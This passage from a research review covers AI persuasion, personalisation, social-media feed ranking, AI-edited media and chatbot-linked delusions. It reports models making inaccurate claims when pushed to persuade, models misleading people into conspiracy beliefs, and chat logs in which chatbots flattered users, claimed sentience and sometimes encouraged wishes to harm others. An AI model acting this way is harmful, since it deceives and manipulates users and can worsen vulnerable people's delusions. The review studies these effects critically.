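| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The most persuasive models included many checkable claims in their replies. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument to fit the listener's moral values, was less effective than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

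The same changes tended to make the models less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that an AI combining all the most effective methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points and make about 30% of its claims inaccurately.

However, the false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, because telling a model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Perhaps people respond to the number of claims because they can't check 20 of them during a short conversation, so true and false ones persuade them about equally.

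Errors may also be more common on one side. In the election experiments, which covered the US, Canada and Poland, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told all of them to be truthful.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

The best-known earlier experiment used AI to correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that people who believe conspiracy theories had rarely heard evidence that answered their own reasons for believing. Many psychologists thought instead that these theories resist evidence because they meet a psychological need. The researchers had 2,190 American believers discuss a conspiracy theory of their choice with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief in the theory fell by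 about 20% on average, so most participants still believed it to a considerable degree. Nieman Lab reports that the reduction was undiminished two months later.

The drop in conspiracy belief lasted much better than the shifts in political opinion. One possible reason is that a conspiracy theory often depends on particular claims, so someone who learns that one of those claims is false permanently loses a reason to believe the theory. Opinions about taxes or immigration rest partly on values, and people keep hearing arguments from both sides.

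AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models did this when researchers instructed them to mislead people. Participants who were corrected immediately afterwards believed the theory less than they had at the start, but someone misled outside an experiment may never receive a correction.

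An AI's ability to change people's views depends partly on whether they regard it as impartial. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Telling people beforehand that the model was biased against their party made its correction 28% less effective, though most of the effect remained.

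### Does knowing the person make an AI more persuasive?

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that personalisation makes AI more persuasive. In the study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that people agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it.

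That often-quoted figure combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of personalisation. Without the personal information, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than a human's, but this difference was not statistically significant. The two estimates imply that the personal information raised the odds by about 49% (1.81 ÷ 1.22). That increase was only just significant (p = 0.04), and only about 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, so the true effect could be much smaller.

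The debate format may also have mattered. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a side to argue, and most debates tended to push people towards the side they had just defended, except those with the personalised GPT-4. Personalisation may therefore have helped stop people from talking themselves into a position, which is different from changing an opinion they already held.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) also found gains, but mostly in how persuasive people thought the messages were. Their studies, with 1,788 people, used ChatGPT to write adverts and political appeals for particular kinds of people, such as an iPhone advert for extroverts. In one preregistered experiment, 320 people each saw one advert and one politician's climate speech. They rated messages that matched their personality or politics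 as more effective (β = 0.25 for the phone and 0.23 for the speech), but they were not willing to pay significantly more for the phone or donate significantly more to the politician (β = 0.04 and 0.08).

Eder and colleagues' comparison of agreeing and disagreeing models showed that ratings are a poor guide to whether a message changes minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites charity experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently affect their donations.

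The choice of comparison can also inflate the apparent benefit of tailoring. The experiment with 320 people compared matching messages with ones written for somebody else, such as an introvert's advert shown to an extrovert, so part of the gap may come from the wrong message putting people off. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) supports this explanation. In its two studies of donation appeals, messages tailored to the wrong person always did worse than generic ones, while correctly tailored messages beat generic ones in only one study.

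Hackenburg and colleagues avoided most of these problems. They measured changes in opinion, compared personalised models with unpersonalised ones, and had enough participants to detect very small effects. They tried three methods of personalisation, ranging from putting people's opinions and reasons in the prompt to training models on personal data. None added more than one point to the change in opinion, and the average gain was 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64).

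This small effect makes sense because even a chatbot with no profile of the person responds to what they say. If someone objects to a housing policy because of their rent, the AI can address rent without having known about it in advance. A profile helps only if it contains something useful that wouldn't otherwise come up in the conversation.

Personalisation has also failed to make written messages more persuasive, so the conversational format can't fully explain why it hasn't helped in conversations. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive with tailoring as without it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result.

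Demographic facts may be the wrong information to use for tailoring. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) discusses the argument that tailoring needs richer information, such as personality or moral values. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accept that later models or methods might show an advantage they missed. But the best evidence so far suggests that a profile adds little to political persuasion. None of these experiments tested an AI that had talked with the same person for years.

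### Making opponents seem less hostile

An AI can also change what people think of their political opponents without changing their views on the issues. Affective polarisation is researchers' term for the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other side. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans discussed an issue they cared about with a chatbot that was presented as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them.

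The comparison group talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. Compared with them, people whose chatbot came from the other party but agreed with them had affective polarisation 5.3 points (about 11%) lower. It was 3.1 points lower among people whose chatbot came from their own party but disagreed with them, mainly because they felt cooler towards their own side, which is a less appealing way to reduce polarisation. Participants' positions on the issue did not change.

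The differences in warmth had disappeared when researchers surveyed participants again at least four weeks later. Participants also found the surprising conversations less satisfying, so few people might seek them out. Since everyone talked to a chatbot, some of the effect could come from the comparison group growing more partisan after talking to an ally.

Arguing with an AI may also help, depending on how the argument is set up. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue for or against their own view, either with an AI or in an essay. Affective polarisation fell more among people who defended their own view while the AI argued the other side (d = 0.21), although classroom research suggests that playing devil's advocate makes people more open-minded.

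Overall, talking to the AI reduced polarisation no more than writing an essay did. Only 58 people wrote essays, so the comparison could have missed a moderate benefit. Warmer feelings towards opponents evidently don't guarantee more democratic attitudes, since among people defending their own view, those who argued with the AI ended up supporting democratic norms less than those who wrote essays (d = 0.35).

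### When people dig in

Some people become more committed to their original view when they hear an opposing argument, which psychologists call a backfire effect. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, looked for it in 336 conversations about US defence spending. All the chatbots used the same facts, but one framed them in favour of cuts, one in favour of increases and one neutrally. On average, people moved in the direction their chatbot favoured. However, a third of conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring cuts hardened their position, as did over half of liberals who talked to the one favouring increases.

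These shares are striking, but some people might have hardened their views after any discussion of the subject. The study was exploratory, covered a single issue and lost about a third of its recruits before the analysis. It also grouped people by which side they were on, not by how extreme their views were, so it doesn't show that people with extreme views are especially likely to harden them.

The larger experiments make widespread backfire unlikely. People who opposed a candidate moved towards that candidate more than supporters did, although supporters had less room to move up the scale. The conspiracy dialogues reduced belief even among committed believers, as Wise and colleagues note. But a positive average can include a minority who moved the other way. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, the personalised GPT-4's advantage was not statistically significant on the topics where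 people held the strongest opinions, but the sample was too small to tell whether the advantage was smaller on those topics.

### From one conversation to years with an assistant

Most studies of AI persuasion test a single occasion, often by asking people to rate one written message, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025). By contrast, someone who uses the same assistant for years chooses the topics, and the assistant normally isn't instructed to persuade them. They may also have little interest in a long political argument, a limit that Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. But a slight slant could affect thousands of answers, and people may be less guarded with an assistant they trust.

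How repeated conversations add up depends on what happens to each shift in opinion after the first month, as well as how much of it survives until then. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month on the same issue, each shifts their opinion by 10 points, and 40% of the shift survives until the next. The total shift will level off at about 17 points if the remainder keeps fading at that rate, but could reach 48 points within a year if the surviving 4 points are permanent. The follow-up surveys fit either pattern. In practice, later conversations would probably have less effect, because the person would have heard the arguments before.

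There is some evidence that AI's influence grows with repeated interaction. Wise and colleagues describe experiments by Glickman and Sharot (2024) in which repeated interaction with a slightly biased AI made people's own judgements more biased, while an accurate AI made them more accurate. People often underestimated how much the AI had influenced them.

In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, participants' views of what is acceptable changed even though nobody had argued for the change. By the end, they agreed more readily that it is fine to turn to chatbots for care (up 0.45 points) and friendship (0.47), and to tell them intimate things (0.74). Personalisation did not speed up this change, and people with a personalised chatbot ended the week less accepting of seeking advice from AI than those with the ordinary one.

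Answering the same questions twice may have caused some of the change. Similarly, the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues found that warm AI made people more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. Both results concern views about AI itself, and daily conversations with a chatbot are directly relevant to those views. The results are therefore weak evidence that an assistant would gradually change someone's views on abortion or taxation.

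### Could many users come to think and talk alike?

If millions of people consult a few similar models, their opinions might converge even if each person changes only slightly. Persuasion experiments are badly suited to detecting this because researchers usually assign the AI to argue for different sides, so its effects on the group partly cancel out. A popular assistant with a consistent slant would push its users in the same direction. Wise and colleagues cite work by Fisher and colleagues (2025) in which politically biased models moved people's opinions towards the models' side, even when it conflicted with their own party's, and recognising the bias gave them little protection.

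Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot's advice brought people's choices closer together, which is direct evidence of convergence, though only within a single session. Convergence is welcome when people are estimating a tax bill, because there is a right answer. It is harder to judge on moral questions, where people might agree because they reasoned better or because they all heard the same few considerations.

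An AI's way of talking can also carry over into conversations with people. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people discuss a social issue with a chatbot and then with another person. Those whose chatbot had always agreed with them used more agreeable language with the other person, while those whose chatbot had always disagreed were more likely to change their opinion. This shows how a shared style of talking might spread, but the study was small and followed people only into their next conversation, so it doesn't establish that such a style has spread.

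Using several assistants may protect people less than they expect. Song and colleagues describe earlier research in which people tended to conform when several chatbots made similar arguments. Someone who checks one assistant's answer against another's may take agreement as independent confirmation, even if both models learned from much the same text.

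## What do personalised feeds and generated media do to self-image and outlook?

A personalised feed can influence people by determining what they see. In field experiments lasting ten days to six months, changing people's feeds shifted their politics slightly or not at all. There is less evidence on self-image. People can take a targeted advert as a comment on who they are, but researchers have shown this only in short experiments.

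### How a feed ranks posts

Recommender systems on most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes and replies. X (2026) has published the steps behind its "For You" feed. The software collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, and searches the rest of the platform for others that match the user's past activity. It removes duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts the user has blocked. A model then uses the person's history of likes, replies and shares to estimate the chance that they will respond to each remaining post in each of 15 ways, such as replying, watching the video or muting the author. The software combines these estimates into a score:

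*score = sum of (weight of each response × predicted chance of that response)*

Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post likely to provoke them ranks lower. The posts with the highest scores appear first, after an adjustment that stops one author from filling the feed.

The company chooses the weights and can easily change them. In 2023, a reply counted for 13.5, a repost for 1 and a like for 0.5, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). One reply therefore counted as much as 27 likes. The table applies those weights to two invented posts.

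| | A friend's photos of a walk | An insult aimed at the user's party |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 4% |
| Chance of a repost | 1% | 2% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 5% |
| Score | 0.245 | 0.715 |
| Does the user want more posts like this? | Yes | No |

The user is five times as likely to like the friend's photos as the insult and would rather see them, but the insult scores almost three times as high. An angry reply counts as much as a friendly one. The insult would score lower if the system also predicted that the user would hide it or block its author, but someone who dislikes a post may argue with it instead.

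In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that even with the published formula, outsiders can't find out why a particular person saw a particular post, because they can't run the trained models. Narayanan was pleased that the 2023 formula seemed to ignore how long people paused on a post while scrolling, since rewarding pauses would promote trashy content that people can't help staring at. X now includes "dwell", the usual term for such pauses, among the responses it predicts.

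### Do people want what the algorithm picks?

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether what people engage with differs from what they prefer. For each of 806 American users of Twitter (now X), they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

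The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political sides (0.24). Readers felt angrier after reading them (0.27) but also slightly happier (0.12), and the political tweets worsened their opinion of their opponents (0.17).

When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall (0.06), but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological list (−0.18). The conflict in the worked example therefore seems to be a real problem for political posts but not for the feed as a whole.

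Ranking posts by what people say they want can make a feed more one-sided. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets this way, anger and hostility fell, mostly because tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side disappeared. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with millions of posts might find polite ones from the other side. Even with the small pool, using hostility to break ties between equally popular tweets reduced hostile content without making the list more one-sided.

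### Adverts as comments on the person

Targeted adverts give people another reason to think that software has formed a view of them. Summers, Smith and Reczek tested whether this affects how people see themselves in *An Audience of One* (2016). Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes one experiment, in which 188 students browsed the web for ten minutes and then saw the same advert for an invented restaurant that served "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the advert was based on their browsing and others that it was based on characteristics such as their age and gender. They gave a third group no explanation.

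Students who thought the advert reflected their browsing were more likely to say it implied they had sophisticated tastes in food, and were more interested in buying a discount voucher for the restaurant. Students who thought it reflected their age and gender were no more interested in the voucher than those who had heard nothing.

The researchers' explanation is that an advert based on a person's behaviour works as a label for that person. In The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are, but can they change you too?*, they compare it to a study in which people who were called charitable after donating became more likely to donate again. This is close to Cooley's looking-glass self, except that the label comes from a marketing system rather than another person. The label can also affect behaviour unrelated to the product. In another experiment, people who believed their browsing had prompted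 an advert for a green product saw themselves as more environmentally conscious and were more likely to give to an environmental cause.

The label worked only if it was plausible. Targeted adverts for outdoor products had no effect on people who weren't interested in the outdoors. They may make an occasional hiker feel more outdoorsy, so they are better at strengthening an existing tendency than at creating a new one.

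These experiments probably overstate the effect of ordinary adverts, because the researchers told participants why they were seeing each one. Outside the laboratory, the usual sign of targeting is a small blue icon, which few people understood according to surveys at the time. The experiments also tested responses to single adverts, so they can't show whether years of targeted advertising have a lasting effect on self-image.

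### Reading a feed as a self-portrait

People can read many more labels for themselves into a video feed than into a single advert. Someone whose TikTok feed fills with videos about anxiety may wonder what the app has inferred about them. If they respond as people did to the targeted adverts, they might start to think of themselves as anxious, particularly if they already suspected they were.

A personalised feed is a poor basis for self-knowledge because it reflects what holds someone's attention, which may be very different from what they are like. By late 2021, TikTok reportedly ranked videos by predicting how long a person would watch and whether they would like or comment. A person may watch a video to the end because they recognise themselves in it, because a friend has the condition it describes, or because the presenter is annoying. A ranking based on predicted watching time counts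 all three as interest.

Feeds that focus on appearance raise a related concern. Psychologists have argued since Leon Festinger's work in the 1950s that people judge themselves partly by comparison with others. Someone who dislikes their skin may linger over flawless faces because they are comparing themselves with them, and a feed that selects posts by viewing time would then show them more such faces. This is a reason to suspect harm, but the experiments on adverts and large feeds don't provide evidence of it. The advert experiments dealt with tastes and values and the feed experiments with politics, so neither measured how much this loop affects people's view of their own looks.

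### The filter-bubble claim

The best-known worry about feeds concerns their effect on beliefs. In 2011, the activist Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" for the idea that personalisation surrounds people with material that suits them. In politics, the worry is that people engage with posts they agree with, so the algorithm shows them more of the same, and that seeing mostly one side makes them more extreme or more hostile to the other.

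The evidence for the first part is mixed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that studies of Google's search engine and YouTube found little sign of filter bubbles. Milli and colleagues cite research in which people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites rather than recommendations. People create much of the one-sidedness themselves by choosing whom to follow.

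On X in 2023, the algorithm slightly increased Democrats' exposure to conservative posts, which made up 9.3% of the political content in their algorithmic feeds, compared with 5.4% in chronological feeds of the accounts they followed. However, the algorithm also promoted political activists, favouring those from the user's own side.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users to test the effect on their political attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments that cut reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, removed political adverts or replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. None of them detectably changed polarisation or other political attitudes. The chronological feed did change how much political content people saw, and they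 used the platforms less.

The experiment with like-minded sources is the most direct test of the filter-bubble claim, and its result counts against the claim. But all these experiments changed the feeds of people who had already used the platforms, often for years, so they can't show how the algorithm had affected those people before the experiments began.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

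Gauthier and colleagues tried to answer that question on X in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. They randomly assigned active US users to one of these feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Some participants switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they already used.

Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. People were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Across all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off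 had almost no effect on opinions. Neither change affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation.

The researchers explain this asymmetry by the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. It showed them more posts from conservative activists and 58% fewer from news organisations, and some users began following those activists. People who later switch to a chronological feed still see the accounts they followed, so turning the algorithm off doesn't take them back to where they started. This could also explain why the chronological feed had no political effect on Facebook and Instagram users.

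New follows can explain only part of the shift in opinion, because the share of people following any conservative account rose by 3.7 percentage points. The explanation also relies on comparing two different groups. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which X users had to choose, and these people used X more and relied on it more for news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but people who choose their own settings may differ in ways the researchers didn't measure. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, which would have been the clearest test of whether its influence lasts.

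The shift was towards conservative positions and seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. This also doesn't fit the idea of a filter bubble very well, because a bubble should have moved Democrats left and Republicans right.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed which posts appeared in the algorithmic feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign, without switching off the algorithm. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and flagged any post with at least four. Before the intervention, about a tenth of the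 posts participants saw met this threshold.

The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's. People who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), while those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. Each result is uncertain on its own, but chance is a less likely explanation because the shifts were similar in size and in opposite directions. Participants probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

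Seeing fewer hostile posts also lowered people's anger by about 5 points as they scrolled, and seeing more raised it by about 5 points. In the survey after the experiment, neither feed had significantly changed the emotions people associated with social media that week. As with the relief people get from a chatbot, the immediate feeling was a poor predictor of how they felt later.

Stray and colleagues ran a much larger and longer test, with 9,386 participants. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension altered Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for five groups and left a sixth group's feeds unchanged. Two of the new rankings moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion or curiosity, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties and the other with posts likely to interest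 both sides. The fifth added articles from 95 news outlets.

On average, the new rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, narrowing the gap between how warmly people felt towards the two parties by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues note that this reverses about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. The comparison makes the effect look large mainly because the rise has been slow, at about 0.6 points a year. Some of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party.

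The overall result only just reached statistical significance and was one of ten main outcomes, so it could be due to chance, although the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction. The rankings did not improve well-being, empathy for opponents or knowledge of the news, even for people whose feeds contained up to 15% news. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, especially those who received the extra news or the posts that challenged stereotypes.

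### Why the feed experiments disagree

The table sets out the main differences between the experiments.

| Experiment | Platform | Change to the feed | Duration | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 election studies | Facebook and Instagram | Chronological order, fewer reshares or fewer like-minded sources | Up to about three months | No detectable effect |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | Algorithm switched on or off | Seven weeks | Opinions moved 0.12 standard deviations when switched on; no change when switched off |
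| Piccardi and colleagues | X | Hostile posts moved up or down | One week | Warmth towards opponents changed by 2 to 2.5 points |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X | Five new rankings | Up to six months | Gap in warmth between parties narrowed by 1.5 points |

The studies disagree partly because the researchers changed different things. A chronological feed can still be full of insults if the user follows people who write them. The extension in the one-week experiment targeted those posts directly, which may be why it affected polarisation, while switching X's algorithm on or off did not.

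A study's findings also depend on which outcome it measures. Opinions about a current event can change in a few weeks, but people's feelings about the two parties may have built up over a lifetime. Many earlier studies focused on polarisation and could have missed changes like those found on X in 2023.

Platforms also differ in how much political content they show. In the one-week experiment, 32% of the posts that participants saw on X concerned politics or social issues, although the researchers had excluded people who saw very few such posts. Reordering a feed of mostly non-political posts, such as holiday photos, has less scope to change people's politics. Results can also go out of date when a company changes its algorithm or priorities, so the findings from 2023 don't necessarily describe X today.

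Longer exposure did not produce larger effects. The six-month experiment narrowed the gap between the parties by 1.5 points, while a single week without hostile posts raised warmth towards opponents by 2.1 points. The figures aren't strictly comparable, partly because the longer experiment altered only desktop browsers and left phones unchanged, whereas participants in the shorter one were supposed to use X only in the browser. Still, these results don't suggest that small weekly effects add up to a large one over six months.

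No randomised study has measured how changing everyone's ranking would affect what people post, because participants in these studies still read posts written for everyone else's algorithm. If a platform changed the ranking for all its users, politicians, journalists and other people seeking attention might write different posts. Stray and colleagues expect this to make the benefits of a better algorithm larger than they could measure. By the same reasoning, a bad algorithm could do more damage than experiments on individuals show.

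### Stories about the user's own future

Recommender systems choose among existing items, but generative AI can create new ones for a single person. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write a story about how a policy problem might affect their own lives. The user fills in a form about their circumstances. One AI agent then writes an opening in which the problem affects them, a second predicts the consequences, and a third turns these into a plot. The user continues the story, and a fourth agent suggests a few words whenever they pause. Participants accepted about 17% of these suggestions.

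The researchers tested the system in two experiments. In the first, with 1,007 people, one group used the system to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the second, with 894 people, the story was about a cyberattack on satellites. Each experiment also had two comparison groups. One read a professionally written story about the same policy area, and the other used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

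| Outcome | Compared with reading a story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding feels personally relevant | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Support for science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite attack feels personally relevant | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Support for satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The results in the first and third rows are less surprising than they look. One question asked people whether they could clearly imagine how funding cuts might affect them, soon after they had spent six minutes imagining those effects. The change in policy support is more informative, but it was consistent only for satellites.

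Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. This would fit the larger effects that AI persuasion tends to have on unfamiliar issues. In both experiments, the estimated effects were also larger among people who knew less about the topic. But the researchers also used different, more detailed questions in the second experiment, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

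It is unclear how much of the effect came from personalisation, because no group used the system to write a generic story about the same problem. The writing itself or the particular scenario could have caused the effect. That comparison would be worth making, since personal details add very little to an AI's political arguments. Personalisation also sometimes went wrong. The system once suggested phoning an aunt who had died, and some participants said they became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy.

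A vivid story can make a risk feel close without giving any reason to think it is likely. The same system could presumably do this for an invented threat, and Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that it could be misused. They argue that writing the story gives people some protection, because writers can reject the system's suggestions and, in these experiments, knew the general scenario beforehand. But someone trying to manipulate people could avoid telling them the scenario and would still control the plot. All the outcomes come from surveys taken straight after the task, so nobody yet knows whether the risks still felt close a week later.

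### Edited pictures and false memories

Generated media can also affect what people remember. Before generative AI, researchers showed participants a doctored childhood photograph and guided them to imagine the event over three interviews. Half formed a complete or partial memory of the event, which had not happened. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI edits could distort memory without an interviewer's help.

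In one study, 200 people looked at 24 images, did an unrelated task, and then saw a second set of images or videos. One group saw the original images again. The other groups saw AI-edited versions, AI-generated videos made from the originals, or AI-generated videos made from the edited versions. Some edits were politically significant, such as adding soldiers to a scene or removing visible effects of climate change.

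People who saw videos of edited images reported 2.05 times as many false memories of the originals as people who saw the originals again. They were 1.19 times as confident in those false memories. When the edits changed people in the picture, 45% of the memories this group reported were false.

Each group had only 50 members, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Participants had seen the originals only briefly and had no personal connection to them. Some may have remembered both versions and confused which came first, which is a milder error than losing the original memory. The effect of an edited photograph of someone's own wedding is harder to predict, because they would have many other memories of the day to check it against but might look at the edited picture for decades.

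Altered selfies would be a natural next test. Phones already offer to remove unwanted details or combine the best parts of several shots, so a person's photo library may gradually show a better-looking version of them. If edited pictures distort people's memories of themselves as they did memories of strangers, that person might compare how they look now with a face they never had. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the researchers chose the pictures and tested people's memory in the same session.

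Feeds of AI-generated video would combine ranking and generation. A recommender system can only pick the existing video with the highest predicted score, whereas a generator could keep making new versions until one scored higher. The feed experiments rearranged or added existing posts, and the memory experiment showed everyone the same set of scenes, so neither tested video generated for individual viewers. To learn how months of such video affect someone's outlook, researchers would have to randomise access to the feed and follow people long after the novelty had worn off.

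## Can chatbots cause or worsen delusions?

Psychiatrists have described patients whose delusions grew stronger while a chatbot agreed with them. There is much weaker evidence that a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, and nobody knows how often either happens.

A delusion is a belief that someone holds rigidly despite good evidence against it. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality, which can also involve hallucinations or disorganised thinking. In 2025, news outlets began writing about "AI psychosis", meaning psychotic symptoms that appear or get worse while someone uses a chatbot heavily. It is not a recognised diagnosis. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) object that people apply the label to anything from believing that an AI puts them in touch with angels to falling in love with one. They also criticise a published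 definition that covers any psychiatric symptom that worsens after intense AI use, so it would include ordinary worry and insomnia.

### Two cases and nineteen chat logs

Eugene Torres, an accountant, started using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe and had to unplug his mind to escape. On the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family, according to press reports that Chandra and colleagues summarise. He had no history of mental illness. But ketamine can itself distort a person's sense of reality, so the chatbot may not have been the only cause.

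Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario, became convinced that he had discovered a mathematical framework that could lead to inventions such as a levitation machine. He spent more than 300 hours talking to ChatGPT in three weeks, according to Weird Darkness' *The Chatbot That Convinced People It Was Alive*. Brooks came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him, but his belief kept growing.

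*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. The researchers used a language model to label the 391,562 messages. Nine logs included pseudoscientific theories, such as one about travelling faster than light, and nine included discussions of whether the AI was conscious. One user tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in 18 of the logs the chatbot claimed or implied that it was.

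In 37.5% of messages, the chatbots said that the user or the user's ideas had great significance. Users wrote about wanting to hurt other people in 82 messages, and the chatbots encouraged them in a third of these cases.

More than 70% of chatbot messages showed some form of sycophancy, but the researchers' definition includes summarising what the user has just said, which a good therapist also does. They also had no logs from equally heavy users who stayed well. ChatGPT may have praised those people just as much, in which case praise alone can't explain why some users became delusional and others didn't.

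### How a delusion could build up between user and chatbot

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, he reasoned that chatbots seem realistic but few people understand how they work, which leaves room for paranoid explanations. He has since put more emphasis on chatbots' tendency to validate users' beliefs, which he says in Aarhus University's *New research* seems to contribute significantly to strengthening grandiose and paranoid delusions.

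*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop between chatbot and user. Suppose someone suspects that their colleagues are plotting against them. The chatbot responds as though the suspicion is plausible, so the person becomes more certain and describes the plot in more detail. The chatbot's next reply builds on that description, which is now part of the text it responds to. The person may also come to trust the chatbot as a friend and spend less time with people who would question the story.

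In the mathematical models of sycophancy, a chatbot misleads the user by selecting or inventing evidence. Dohnány and colleagues add that the chatbot's manner may also change during a conversation. They tested this in 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work, with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that the model can pick up a user's paranoia, but a model told to act paranoid is a poor guide to how a real person would respond. The study that fitted statistical models to real chat logs is better evidence that users and chatbots influence each other.

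There is also direct evidence that chatbots handle delusional statements badly. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* found that all three versions of ChatGPT it tested often replied inappropriately to prompts that a person with psychosis might write. GPT-5 did better than the free version.

*Characterizing the spiral* proposes that personalisation might strengthen the loop, but nobody has yet compared delusions between people whose chatbots store information about them and people whose chatbots don't.

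### Causing, triggering and shaping an illness

The claim that a chatbot "caused" someone's psychosis could mean three different things:

- The person would never have become psychotic without the chatbot.
- The person was already predisposed to psychosis, and the chatbot set off an episode, much as losing a job or going without sleep might.
- The illness was already under way, and the chatbot gave the delusions their subject or made them stronger.

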